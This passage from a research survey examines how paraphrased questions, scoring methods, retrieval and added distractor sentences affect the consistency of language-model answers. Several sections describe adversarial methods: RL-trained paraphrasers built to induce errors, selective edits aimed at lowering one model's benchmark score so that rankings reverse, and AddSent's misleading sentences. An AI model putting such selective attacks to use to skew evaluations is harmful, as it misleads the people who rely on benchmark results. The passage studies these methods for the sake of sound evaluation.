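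The next step removed paraphrases that were too close to the original, because near-copies would make a model look consistent without testing it much. The researchers counted the words the two questions shared, divided by the length of the shorter question, and kept only paraphrases that scored below 0.8.

This filter does not check meaning. The nurse's question has 16 words, and "An adult patient's eGFR is 25. How much torvexine can this patient have per day at most?" shares 6 of them, for a score of 0.38, so the filter would keep it. Replacing "eGFR" with "creatinine clearance" lowers the score to 0.31, so the filter would keep the faulty version too. It would remove "What is the maximum daily dose of torvexine for an adult?", but only because all 11 of its words appear in the original. It also discards most single-word substitutions, which users make often.

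GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each paraphrase was interchangeable with the original, meaning it had the same assumptions and no added or missing constraints. This step can catch dropped exceptions and changed presuppositions. But the same model wrote the paraphrases, so if it treats eGFR and creatinine clearance as synonyms, it may both make the swap and approve it.

A smaller model then checked for *entailment* in both directions. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The patient is an adult with an eGFR of 25" entails "the patient is an adult", but not the reverse, so if a rewording drops a condition, the check should fail in one direction. Entailment applies only loosely to questions, because they are neither true nor false. A general-purpose model may also fail to distinguish two technical terms that differ in meaning.

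Five people judged about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA. People can notice changes that the automatic checks miss, but they need to know the subject. Someone without clinical training might well accept the creatinine clearance question. Checking a sample also only estimates the number of bad paraphrases, and those outside the sample stay in the test.

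Error rates can also vary greatly with the type of rewording. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic filters with human judgments of 4,452 paraphrases written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. People accepted 93% of the changes to a formal style that the filters accepted, but only 67% of the synonym substitutions and 43% of the switches between active and passive. Some of the paraphrases that people rejected kept the meaning but sounded unnatural or made changes that the instructions had ruled out.

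### How much inconsistency bad paraphrases can create

If a few per cent of paraphrases are bad, they can affect a large share of questions, because each question has several paraphrases. If a share b of all paraphrases is bad, the bad ones are scattered at random, and each question has k paraphrases, the chance that a question has at least one bad paraphrase is 1 − (1 − b)ᵏ. The table uses eight paraphrases per question, close to the GSM8K average of 8.44, and assumes that whenever people and the automatic checks disagreed, the checks had accepted a bad paraphrase.

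| Benchmark | Bad paraphrases | Questions with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2.0% | 15% |
| SimpleQA | 3.1% | 22% |
| MATH-500 | 5.4% | 36% |
| GSM8K | 7.6% | 47% |

If every bad paraphrase on GSM8K changed the correct answer, a perfect model would appear to fail at least one wording of nearly half the questions. Its average accuracy would drop by about 7 points, more than that of any of the 13 models did on that benchmark. GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers to only 15% of the questions, so many of the bad paraphrases must have left the answer unchanged or been wordings of the same questions. Bad paraphrases could still, in principle, explain all of GPT-4.1's apparent inconsistency.

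The mismatch rate is less sensitive to scattered bad paraphrases because it depends on the answer to most wordings. At least five of a question's eight paraphrases would have to be bad to make a majority. If bad paraphrases were spread at random, that would happen to fewer than one question in 8,000. But they probably cluster, since some questions are harder to reword than others. In the extreme case, 7.6% of questions would have only bad paraphrases, and a perfect model's mismatch rate could reach 7.6%.

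Stricter checks suggest that such clustering does occur. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B.

The researchers conclude that their findings hold under stricter filtering. This is convincing for the weaker models, but the stricter filtering removed between a third and a half of the apparent mismatch for the two GPT-4.1 models. That drop is about a dozen questions for each model, so the exact proportion is uncertain. Bad paraphrases become a bigger problem as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

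If checking every pair is impractical, a tester can check only the pairs where the model's answer changed. This removes false flips, but it misses cases where the model gave the same answer to two questions that needed different answers.

### Paraphrases chosen because they cause errors

Ordinary paraphrase tests use rewordings written without regard to how the tested model will respond. An adversarial search tries many rewordings and keeps the ones that make the model fail. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but it also tends to pick out faulty paraphrases, because changing the meaning of a question is an easy way to change the answer.

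*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) examined five automatic attacks, which edit words or letters until a model's correct answer becomes wrong. Earlier studies had counted every such change as a success, which can inflate results. Gupta and colleagues counted it only if the true answer had stayed the same and a separate program had failed to recognise the text as an attack. With both conditions applied, the success rate of one attack, TextFooler, against the model GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%.

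Some of that fall is unrelated to meaning, because the researchers had trained the detector on TextFooler's own edits. More relevant is that three of the attacks changed the true answer about 40% of the time on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, did so more often. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, the rates were between 11% and 32%. These figures are rough, because they rely on GPT-4's labels for 100 examples per task, and an estimated 10% to 20% of those labels were wrong.

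Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) later adopted part of this correction in *Hallucination-R1*, counting a failure only if a judge model finds that the paraphrase means the same as the original. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, to teach a small Qwen model to write paraphrases that cause errors.

In the first stage of training, a paraphrase received a reward if DeepSeek-V3 judged that it kept the meaning, and a larger one if it also differed from other paraphrases of the same question. The second stage used questions that another small Qwen model could answer correctly in their original wording. A paraphrase received an extra reward only if it led that model to a wrong answer. The instructions also specified confusing styles, such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language.

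The resulting paraphrases also caused errors in models that were not used in the training. Among TruthfulQA questions that GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer 6.2% of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 14.6% of the questions. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 55.1% and 87.0%.

Much of the effect seems to come from the instructions rather than the training. DeepSeek-V3, given the same instructions but no extra training, wrote single paraphrases that caused errors on 50.8% of the TruthfulQA questions that Qwen2.5-7B had originally answered correctly, compared with 45.5% for the trained paraphraser.

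The judge is another source of uncertainty, because training rewards any change of meaning that causes an error and that the judge misses. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of the first paraphrases on TruthfulQA, while people checking a sample of 100 questions accepted 83%. That four-point gap is small compared with Llama's 55.1%, but it could account for much of GPT-5's 6.2%.

Training on these paraphrases can also make a model more consistent. After Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on them, the share of SimpleQuestions items it answered correctly in every accepted wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%. The share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%, so the model became more reliable without appearing to learn more facts.

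### Rewordings aimed at one model

In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) searched for edits that would lower one model's score without affecting others. The target model must give the correct answer to the original question but not give that same answer to the edited version, while every other model must give it to both.

The researchers tested this on 285 MMLU questions. When they aimed BAE at Mistral-7B, its accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%. Such edits can reverse a ranking, as when Llama-3.2-11B went from 10 points ahead of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B to one point behind it. The researchers also trained a model to write whole paraphrases aimed at Qwen2.5-7B. These paraphrases lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 10 points and affected the other models much less.

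BAE changed the true answer more often than the other attacks in the study by Gupta and colleagues, so some of the edited questions may no longer have had the same answer. Requiring the other models to keep choosing the original answer offers some protection, because they would be less likely to do so if the question no longer supported it. When Dubrovsky and colleagues relaxed this condition, their paraphrases often lost the original meaning.

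The results show that a company could make a competitor look worse by choosing which paraphrases to publish. The same bias can arise by accident if a tester collects questions that one model gets wrong and then uses them to compare that model with others.

### Why a search does not measure failures among users

The failure rate among users depends on how often they choose each wording:

failure rate = sum over all wordings of (share of users who choose the wording × chance that the model fails on it)

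A search looks for wordings that are likely to make the model fail, however rarely people use them. Suppose there are 200 ways to ask the nurse's question and the model fails on two of them. A thorough search will find a failure every time, but if nurses use all 200 wordings equally often, they will get a wrong answer only 1% of the time. If both of the failing wordings contain a contorted double negative, the true rate is probably much lower.

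The rate could be higher for some users, for example if people writing in a second language tend to use one of the failing wordings. Ordinary machine paraphrases don't show whether this happens either. Chataigner and colleagues argue that unconstrained paraphrasing produces a different mix of wordings from the one people use. Faghih and colleagues regard their own results as a lower bound, because real questions vary more than their paraphrases do. That may be true, but bad paraphrases also inflate their figures.

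A search can still show that a failure exists. A hospital would want to know about a natural wording that leads to twice the permitted dose, even if few nurses would use it.

### When scoring mistakes a change of format for a change of answer

Even a perfect paraphrase can produce a false flip if it changes how the model presents its answer. Suppose a model answers the nurse's question with "20 mg" and answers a paraphrase of it with "This patient can have up to 20 mg a day". *Exact-match scoring*, which requires the reply to be identical to a reference answer, marks the longer reply wrong. Searching the reply for "20 mg" fixes this case, but it would miss "twenty milligrams" and accept "40 mg, not 20 mg".

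Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small models on 150 requests, each reworded in five ways. When the original request called for just a label or a single choice, the rewordings often led models to reply in conversational prose, which was graded incorrectly under exact-match scoring.

More lenient scoring would not have solved the whole problem, because only about 22% of the replies to reworded requests of this kind contained the correct label as a whole word. The others may have been wrong or expressed the right answer in different words. The required format is also part of a request, so if a rewording leaves out "reply with one word", a model that replies with a sentence has not made a mistake.

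The scoring method can create large differences in measured accuracy even when a model's answers barely change. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the content of the question. When they scored Gemma-2 on a multiple-choice science test by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged Gemma-2's written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

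Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompt wording comes largely from how answers are scored. Their results support this for average accuracy, but less clearly for individual answers. People marked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and for 73% of the questions the answers were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 prompt templates. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template. That share ranged from 12% on SimpleQA to 48% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

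Judge models recognise more correct answers than exact matching does, but they raise the problem of equivalent wordings again, this time in the judge's instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge can agree well with people on average and still change individual verdicts when its instructions are reworded. It can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt. The reworded instructions may themselves differ in meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares several prompts for scoring answers from 1 to 5. One defines all five scores, while others define only 1 and 5 and leave the meaning of a 3 open.

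Random judging errors add up across wordings, as bad paraphrases do. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of correct answers as incorrect, a model that correctly answers all nine wordings of every question will appear to fail at least one wording for about 17% of the questions. On the factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by using the same judging instructions for every wording and accepting a mark only if at least three of four judge models agreed.

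## How rewording affects the search for passages and the reading of them

Supplying a passage should make a model's answers more consistent when a question is reworded. A model answering closed-book must recall the fact from its parameters, which works better with some wordings than others. With the torvexine protocol in its input, the model only has to find the right sentence, which is the same however the nurse phrases the question. In a RAG system, though, rewording the question can also change which passages the model receives.

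### Two conditions for a steady answer

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) describe what an ideal RAG system would do in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*. They treat a question as a fact F, such as where Anne Redpath died, combined with a template T, the sentence pattern that asks for it. R is the set of retrieved passages, O is the answer, ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

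- Given the fact, the retrieved passages do not depend on the wording: R ⊥ T | F
- Given the fact and the passages, the answer does not depend on the wording: O ⊥ T | R, F

A system that met both conditions would be perfectly consistent, apart from any random variation between runs, though not necessarily right.

Hagström and colleagues expected retrieval to help because a retriever only has to match a question to existing text and, unlike a language model, cannot make up facts. Researchers can test whether rewording affects retrieval by comparing the passages found for each wording. They can test whether it affects how the language model uses those passages by supplying the same ones for every wording and checking whether the answers still change.

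### Testing the conditions on Atlas

Hagström and colleagues ran both tests on Atlas, a RAG model whose smaller version, Atlas-base, has 330 million parameters. For each wording, its retriever found 20 passages in a 2017 copy of Wikipedia. The questions came from ParaRel\*, a cleaned-up version of Elazar and colleagues' ParaRel collection. ParaRel listed some facts twice with different answers, such as both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. The researchers removed such cases, which left 21,830 facts of 30 kinds. As in ParaRel, the models chose from a list of candidate answers, and the consistency score is pairwise agreement.

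| Model | Passages | Consistency | Accuracy on one standard wording | Facts right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | None | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-65B | None | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Atlas-base | None | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Atlas-base | Retrieved separately for each wording | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Atlas-base | The same relevant passages for every wording | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
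| Atlas-base | The same passages about a different subject | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Atlas-base | The same random passages | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

With retrieval, Atlas-base was slightly more consistent than LLaMA-65B, which has about 200 times as many parameters. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the two models got almost the same share of facts right in every wording.

When Atlas received the same irrelevant passages for every wording of a question, its answers were about as inconsistent as with no passages at all. Keeping the passages the same is therefore not enough to make the answers consistent. Relevant passages seem to help because they contain the answer.

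On average, Atlas retrieved about half of the same 20 passages for two wordings of the same fact, compared with about 1% for questions about different subjects. Even when the relevant passages were identical, it gave different answers to 21% of pairs of wordings. Holding the passages constant removed only about a fifth of the inconsistency (0.05 out of 0.26), so most of it arose after the search.

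The researchers also checked how often each candidate answer appeared in the retrieved text. When two wordings got different answers, the model tended to choose answers that appeared less often. The reader may have relied less on the passages in those cases, but the correct answer also appeared less prominently, so the search may instead have worked less well for those facts.

Some of the remaining inconsistency comes from the test itself. The candidate birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland, and a model that answers Glasgow to one wording and Scotland to another counts as inconsistent even though both can be true. Filling in the templates automatically also produced awkward sentences, such as someone "died at" Edinburgh, and all the models were less consistent on these.

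The comparison between models is less reliable than the experiments on Atlas alone. Atlas and LLaMA were trained on different data, and fill-in-the-blank sentences suit Atlas better. Atlas without passages is also a weak control, because Atlas was trained to use passages. However, BERT-large and T5-base, which Atlas was built from, scored about the same as Atlas without passages, which makes the benefit of retrieval more credible.

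Retrieval can also add inconsistency. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave models multiple-choice questions and varied the prompt around them, for example by shuffling the answer options. Without retrieval, accuracy on Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, varied by less than half a percentage point, but models changed their choice on more than half of the questions. Retrieval reduced errors overall but introduced new inconsistencies, because changing the prompt also changed the search results.

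This does not contradict the results for Atlas. Retrieval reduces the inconsistency caused by unreliable recall, but it adds some when rewording a question changes which passages are found. Answers become more consistent only if the first effect is larger.

### Measuring the retriever, the reader and the whole system

Hamman and colleagues, whose main aim was to train more consistent readers, defined three measures that apply to any RAG system.

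*Retriever consistency* is how much the sets of documents found for two wordings overlap. It equals the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either set, averaged over all pairs of wordings:

retriever consistency = mean of |R(p) ∩ R(q)| ÷ |R(p) ∪ R(q)|

Here p and q are two wordings, and R(p) and R(q) are the documents found for them.

*Whole-system consistency* is how often the answers agree when the retriever searches separately for each wording.

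*Reader consistency* is how often they agree when the reader gets the same documents for every wording, namely those found for the original question.

The overlap measure gives lower numbers than people might expect. If two searches each return five documents and have three in common, they return seven different documents in total, so the score is 3/7, or 43%. A score of 32.5% means about two and a half shared documents out of five. In the Atlas study, different wordings shared half of their 20 passages, which would score about 34% on this measure. Hagström and colleagues called their retriever quite consistent, whereas Hamman and colleagues called similar scores low.

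Hamman and colleagues used five paraphrases of each question, written by Llama-3.1-70B. The retriever picked five documents from Wikipedia, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered, always choosing the most probable token. Another model then judged whether each pair of answers was consistent. TriviaQA has short factual questions. HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue have questions that require facts from several documents, and ELI5 has questions that call for explanations several sentences long. The last column shows how much of the whole system's inconsistency remained when the researchers held the documents constant.

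| Question set | Retriever consistency | Whole-system consistency | Reader consistency | Inconsistency remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% | 52% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% | 75% |
| 2Wiki | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 68% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% | 58% |
| ELI5 | 27.1% | 62.8% | 74.2% | 69% |

On TriviaQA, 22.2% of answer pairs disagreed when each wording had its own search. Giving every wording the same documents cut this to 11.5%, so about half of the disagreement remained. On MuSiQue, disagreement fell from 51.8% to 30.3%, the largest drop in percentage points, but about 58% of it remained. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, showed the same pattern, with 46% to 78% of the disagreement remaining.

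Rewording the questions hardly changed average accuracy, as in the closed-book studies by Faghih and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer to 56.0% of the original TriviaQA questions and 55.0% of the paraphrases. On HotpotQA the figures were 37.0% and 36.4%.

When the documents were fixed, writing out reasoning steps before answering made the reader, Llama-3.1-8B, less consistent on all five question sets, by between 2 and 9 percentage points.

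### Why fixing the documents does not separate the causes

The search and the reader can interact, so the experiment does not show that each causes exactly half of the inconsistency on TriviaQA.

Suppose the reader finds the torvexine limit only if the protocol is the first document or the question contains the words "maximum daily dose". The original question contains those words, and the search ranks the protocol first for it. A paraphrase leaves them out, and the search ranks the protocol fourth, so the two questions get different answers. The disagreement would disappear if the reader were given the paraphrase with the original's documents, or the original wording with the paraphrase's documents, so either change would appear to account for the whole problem.

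An unfamiliar wording and a badly placed protocol could also each be enough to cause the error, in which case fixing only one would not remove it. To detect such interactions, a tester would need to vary the documents while keeping the wording fixed, which the three measures do not cover.

Using the original question's documents for every paraphrase can also change the quality of the evidence. Exact accuracy on the paraphrases rose from 55.0% to 58.7% on TriviaQA and from 8.3% to 11.0% on MuSiQue, but fell from 36.4% to 33.7% on HotpotQA. Some of the change in consistency may therefore come from better or worse evidence, not just from using the same evidence for every wording.

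The overlap between documents also doesn't show how much harm a changed search does. On TriviaQA, different wordings led to less similar documents than on 2Wiki, but the answers agreed more often. Many Wikipedia pages may contain the answer to a trivia question, and the model may be able to answer without them. In a hospital's collection, two searches that each return five documents might share only the torvexine protocol, an overlap of one in nine, and both would still supply the right limit. Two other searches might share four of their five documents, an overlap of 67%, but if only one of them finds the protocol, the other is missing the document that gives the limit.

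The paraphrases and the judging also introduce uncertainty. The model that wrote the TriviaQA paraphrases was given the correct answer and instructed to keep it valid, which helps prevent changes to the answer but does not guarantee that the questions are equivalent. For short answers, the judge received only the two answers, not the question, so it could not always determine whether a difference mattered. The researchers also used different judges for Llama and Qwen, which makes the two models' scores hard to compare.

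The samples also seem small. The standard system's accuracies on the original questions are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per set, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The study's main limit is that both readers were small models, even for October 2025, when it appeared. On MuSiQue, they gave exactly the right answer to only 8% and 4% of the original questions. A model that is usually wrong can give different wrong answers when a question is reworded. A stronger reader would probably be more consistent overall, and if it reliably found the answer in any suitable passage, most of the remaining inconsistency would come from searches that missed those passages.

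Newer systems provide some evidence for this. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tested paraphrased questions about geographic data and research tools. Its system, Smart Search, found 70% of the right catalogue items in its first ten results, compared with 37% for a simpler RAG system. According to the study, the remaining errors came more from missing documents and incomplete answers than from statements that the documents did not support.

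Smart Search scored 66 out of 100 for correctness on these paraphrases, behind GPT-5.5 (77) and Claude Opus 4.7 (74). Claude Opus 4.7 may have had an advantage because it wrote the paraphrases. The test measured correctness, not agreement between wordings, so it does not show how consistent any of these systems were.

### Finding which component a rewording affects

Different kinds of rewording can affect different parts of a system. To test this, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, measured how many of the right passages the retriever found, how well the reader answered with no passages, how well it answered with only the correct passages, and how well the whole system worked. They combined four retrievers with three readers of 7 to 8 billion parameters, making 12 systems, and ran more than 1,092 experiments.

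The questions came from HotpotQA, Natural Questions (NQ, real Google searches) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). The researchers changed each question in five ways. GPT-4o added redundant text, made the tone more formal or made the question more ambiguous, and a program put typing errors in 10% or 25% of the words.

Some of these changes alter the question's meaning. One ambiguous version asks when the Cannes film festival "might" be held instead of when it takes place, and others replace a specific word such as "rapper" with a general one such as "artist". A system may be right to give a different answer to a vaguer question.

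The results for typing errors show that closed-book tests are an unreliable way to predict how a reader will behave with a passage. Typing errors greatly reduced closed-book accuracy, but accuracy mostly recovered when the reader had the correct passages, especially when only 10% of the words had errors. This is probably because the passage contains the correct spelling. If a nurse types "torvexime" and the protocol is in the input, the reader can easily match the misspelling to the drug name in the protocol.

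But the retriever still has to find the protocol. Retrievers that match keywords coped better with typing errors than *dense* retrievers, which compare numerical representations of meaning. This may be because a keyword search can still match the correctly spelled words. That would help little with "torvexime", since only the drug's name distinguishes its protocol from those for other drugs. Dense retrievers coped better with redundant text.

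Those dense retrievers were fairly small. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested newer ones built from large language models on misspellings, paraphrases and three other kinds of variation. The paper suggests that training on large amounts of untidy web text may make retrievers better at handling misspellings, but says its results do not establish this.

To see which component mattered most, Perçin and colleagues correlated changes in the whole system's results with changes in the retriever's and the reader's results. The table gives the correlations with BGE-base as the retriever and Llama-3.1-8B as the reader. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two results always changed together, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. "Reader" refers to the reader's results when it received only the correct passages.

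| Change to the question | BioASQ, retriever | BioASQ, reader | NQ, retriever | NQ, reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant text | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Formal tone | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Ambiguity | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Typing errors, 10% of words | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Typing errors, 25% of words | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The whole system's results followed the retriever's for every kind of change on NQ, but only for typing errors on the biomedical questions. Redundant or ambiguous wording in the biomedical questions seems to have mainly affected how the reader used the passages. A hospital that improved only its search might therefore fix its problems with misspelled questions but not with long-winded ones.

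All of these correlations are weak. Even at the highest, 0.40, a straight-line relationship with one result can account for only 16% of the variation in the other (0.40 squared). The BioASQ correlations are also uncertain, because the 378 altered questions of each type came from only about 75 originals. These figures can help researchers choose which component to examine first, but they don't measure how much of the problem each component causes.

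### Systems that decide whether to search

The systems described so far always search once before answering. *Adaptive RAG* systems decide while answering whether to search and what to search for, so a new wording can also change those decisions. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems. DRAGIN searches when token probabilities and other internal signals suggest that the model is uncertain. In Search-o1, the model writes its own search requests while it works through the question.

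The researchers took 500 questions from each of six sets and rewrote each one in six ways: informally, in a form that was harder to read, as a statement, as a command, with spelling errors and with grammatical errors. Twelve volunteers also wrote two versions each of 600 of the questions in their own words.

For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the human rewrites changed the decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases. A case counts even if only one of the two rewrites changed the decision, so the average rate per rewrite is lower unless both always changed it together. If only one rewrite had changed it in each of these cases, the average rate would be 27.5%.

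Random variation does not explain these changes. On SQuAD, a set of questions about single facts, decisions changed in 44.6% of cases even when the model always chose the most probable token. The rate was similar when the model chose tokens more randomly.

A changed decision about whether to search is harmful only when the model needs a search and does not make one. If the model already knows the answer, it may be right with or without a search. Jang and colleagues counted a search as needed if the model could not answer correctly without one. When questions contained spelling errors, models skipped a needed search in up to 9.4% of cases.

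Accuracy fell most sharply with spelling errors. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model running Search-o1, answered 63.4% of the original 2Wiki questions correctly and 50.6% of the misspelled ones. The table gives averages over three runs, which differ slightly from these figures.

| Version of the question | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.2% | 60.2% | 33.8% |
| Statement | 63.4% | 57.4% | 31.2% |
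| Command | 63.7% | 58.6% | 32.0% |
| Harder to read | 63.9% | 58.0% | 29.2% |
| Informal | 59.4% | 55.4% | 28.4% |
| Grammatical errors | 60.9% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Spelling errors | 49.0% | 51.7% | 24.0% |
| Human rewrite | 57.5% | 52.5% | 27.0% |

The statements and commands are the closest to true paraphrases because they ask for the same thing in ordinary English. They lowered accuracy by less than 3 points or not at all, except on SQuAD, where the drop was 5 to 7 points. The SQuAD results varied by several points from run to run, however.

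The misspelled questions are not strict paraphrases. One begins, "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme", and a careful human reader would have to guess what it means. The questions made hard to read are also doubtful paraphrases. For example, one asks by whom a director's progeny "is constituted". Users make mistakes, so it is useful to know how systems handle them, but a drop in accuracy on such questions is not evidence that a system gives different answers to equally clear wordings.

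The human rewrites are not always equivalent to the originals either. The instructions allowed volunteers to add or leave out information as long as the original answer still fitted. One original question asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier. The rewrite asks which director was born first, so its natural answer is a person, not a film. The scoring only checked whether the original answer appeared in the reply, so a model that correctly named only the director would have been marked wrong.

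The volunteers rewrote only 100 questions from each set, so the choice of questions may also explain part of the difference from the original scores. All the volunteers were researchers familiar with AI tools, and they saw the answer before rewriting each question, so their wordings may differ from those of ordinary users.

The example about the two directors also shows how a small difference can grow over several searches. The system's first two searches were almost identical for both versions of the question and found useful documents. On the third, the system searched for a director's year of birth when given the original, but searched again for the director's name when given the rewrite. By the fourth search for the rewrite, it was looking for a Korean film director and finding none of the right documents.

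Jang and colleagues describe a causal chain in which short, unusual wordings make later searches drift, the system then misses the documents it needs, and accuracy falls. The evidence for each link is a correlation. The more a rewrite's searches differed from the original's, the more the retrieved documents differed (a correlation of 0.75 in magnitude). Differences in searches correlated less strongly with missing the right documents (0.35), and missing those documents correlated weakly with lower accuracy (0.20). Harder or less clearly worded questions could also cause both the drift and the errors.

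Rewording a question can change how often a system searches without making its answers less accurate. When the researchers turned 2Wiki questions into statements or commands, the number of searches QwQ-32B made with Search-o1 changed by an average of about 80% per question, while accuracy stayed about the same. The increases and decreases largely cancel out. In a separate test with a dense retriever, the average number of searches was 4.9 for the original questions, 4.8 for statements and 5.1 for commands. Some of the changes for individual questions are probably random, because the model picked tokens partly at random in these runs and the researchers did not subtract the variation between repeated runs of the same wording.

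The problem also occurred with dense retrieval and in more than one family of models. With the dense retriever, QwQ-32B's accuracy on 2Wiki fell from 59.2% to 45.8% for misspelled questions and to 43.4% for human rewrites. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, fell from 27.0% to 14.6% on human rewrites of 2Wiki questions, but only from 17.0% to 16.0% on SQuAD.

### Changing the question and the passage together

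The wording of both the question and the document can vary. A system might handle a reworded question about torvexine and also a reworded protocol, yet fail when the two have few words in common. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested such combinations in *RARE*. They generated 48,322 questions from more than 400 reports on finance, economics and public policy, and tested nine models on 6,000 of the questions.

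The changes to questions included typing errors, synonyms, different grammar and irrelevant additions. The researchers reworded the passages by using a language model to translate them into another language and back, which should keep the answer. They also made versions with the answer removed and used passages found by three real retrievers.

Each response counts as robust (1) or not robust (0), and the scores are averages:

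- The question score covers reworded questions with the correct passage.
- The document score covers the original question with altered passages.
- The retrieval score covers the original question with passages from the real retrievers.
- The overall score covers every combination of a version of the question and a version of the passage.

| Model | Question score | Document score | Retrieval score | Overall score |
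|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.542 |

Seven of the nine models that Zeng and colleagues tested scored lowest on altered documents. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, scored lower on retrieval, so the results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that altered documents are the weakest point for every model.

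The document score also measures something different from the question score. A model that can answer closed-book must give the right answer whatever the passage contains. A model that cannot must answer correctly when the passage contains the answer and decline when it does not. If someone deletes the dose limits from the torvexine protocol, a model that replies that the protocol gives no limit is robust, and one that guesses "20 mg" is not, even though 20 mg was the right answer before the deletion. A low document score may therefore mean that a model rarely declines to answer, not that reworded passages confuse it.

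The question score does not isolate the effect of rewording either. GPT-4.1's score of 0.645 means it answered about 65% of the altered questions correctly when it had the right passage. The formula does not compare this with the model's accuracy on the original questions, so the other 35% includes questions it would have got wrong in any wording. Many of the questions require facts from several passages, and models generally did worse on those.

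Automatic marking adds further uncertainty. If a reply did not contain the reference answer, a program compared numerical representations of the two texts and accepted the reply if their similarity was above 0.9. This allows for different phrasing, but two sentences that differ only in a figure can also score as very similar. That is a serious weakness in a test based on financial reports, where the figure is often the whole answer.

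The overall score averages combined changes with simpler cases, so it does not show whether combining changes causes extra failures. A tester could check this by taking the questions that a model answers correctly both when only the question is reworded and when only the passage is reworded, then counting how many it gets wrong when both are reworded.

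## Adding misleading or irrelevant text beside the right passage

A passage often contains only one sentence that looks like an answer, so rewording the question does not test whether a model can tell the right sentence from a similar one. To test this, researchers keep the question and the right passage unchanged and add other text, called distractors. The correct answer stays the same, so if the model switches to a wrong one, the cause is either the added text or random variation between runs. Distractors differ from planted instructions, which are meant to change the model's task.

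### How AddSent builds a distractor

Jia and Liang designed an early test of this kind, called AddSent, for SQuAD, in which each question is about a paragraph from Wikipedia and the answer is a phrase in that paragraph. AddSent puts one extra sentence at the end of the paragraph. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the steps are:

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here it changes "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign".
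2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. A set of about 50 grammatical rules combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five people each correct the sentence's grammar. Three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

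AddSent then tries every approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, adds one approved version at random.

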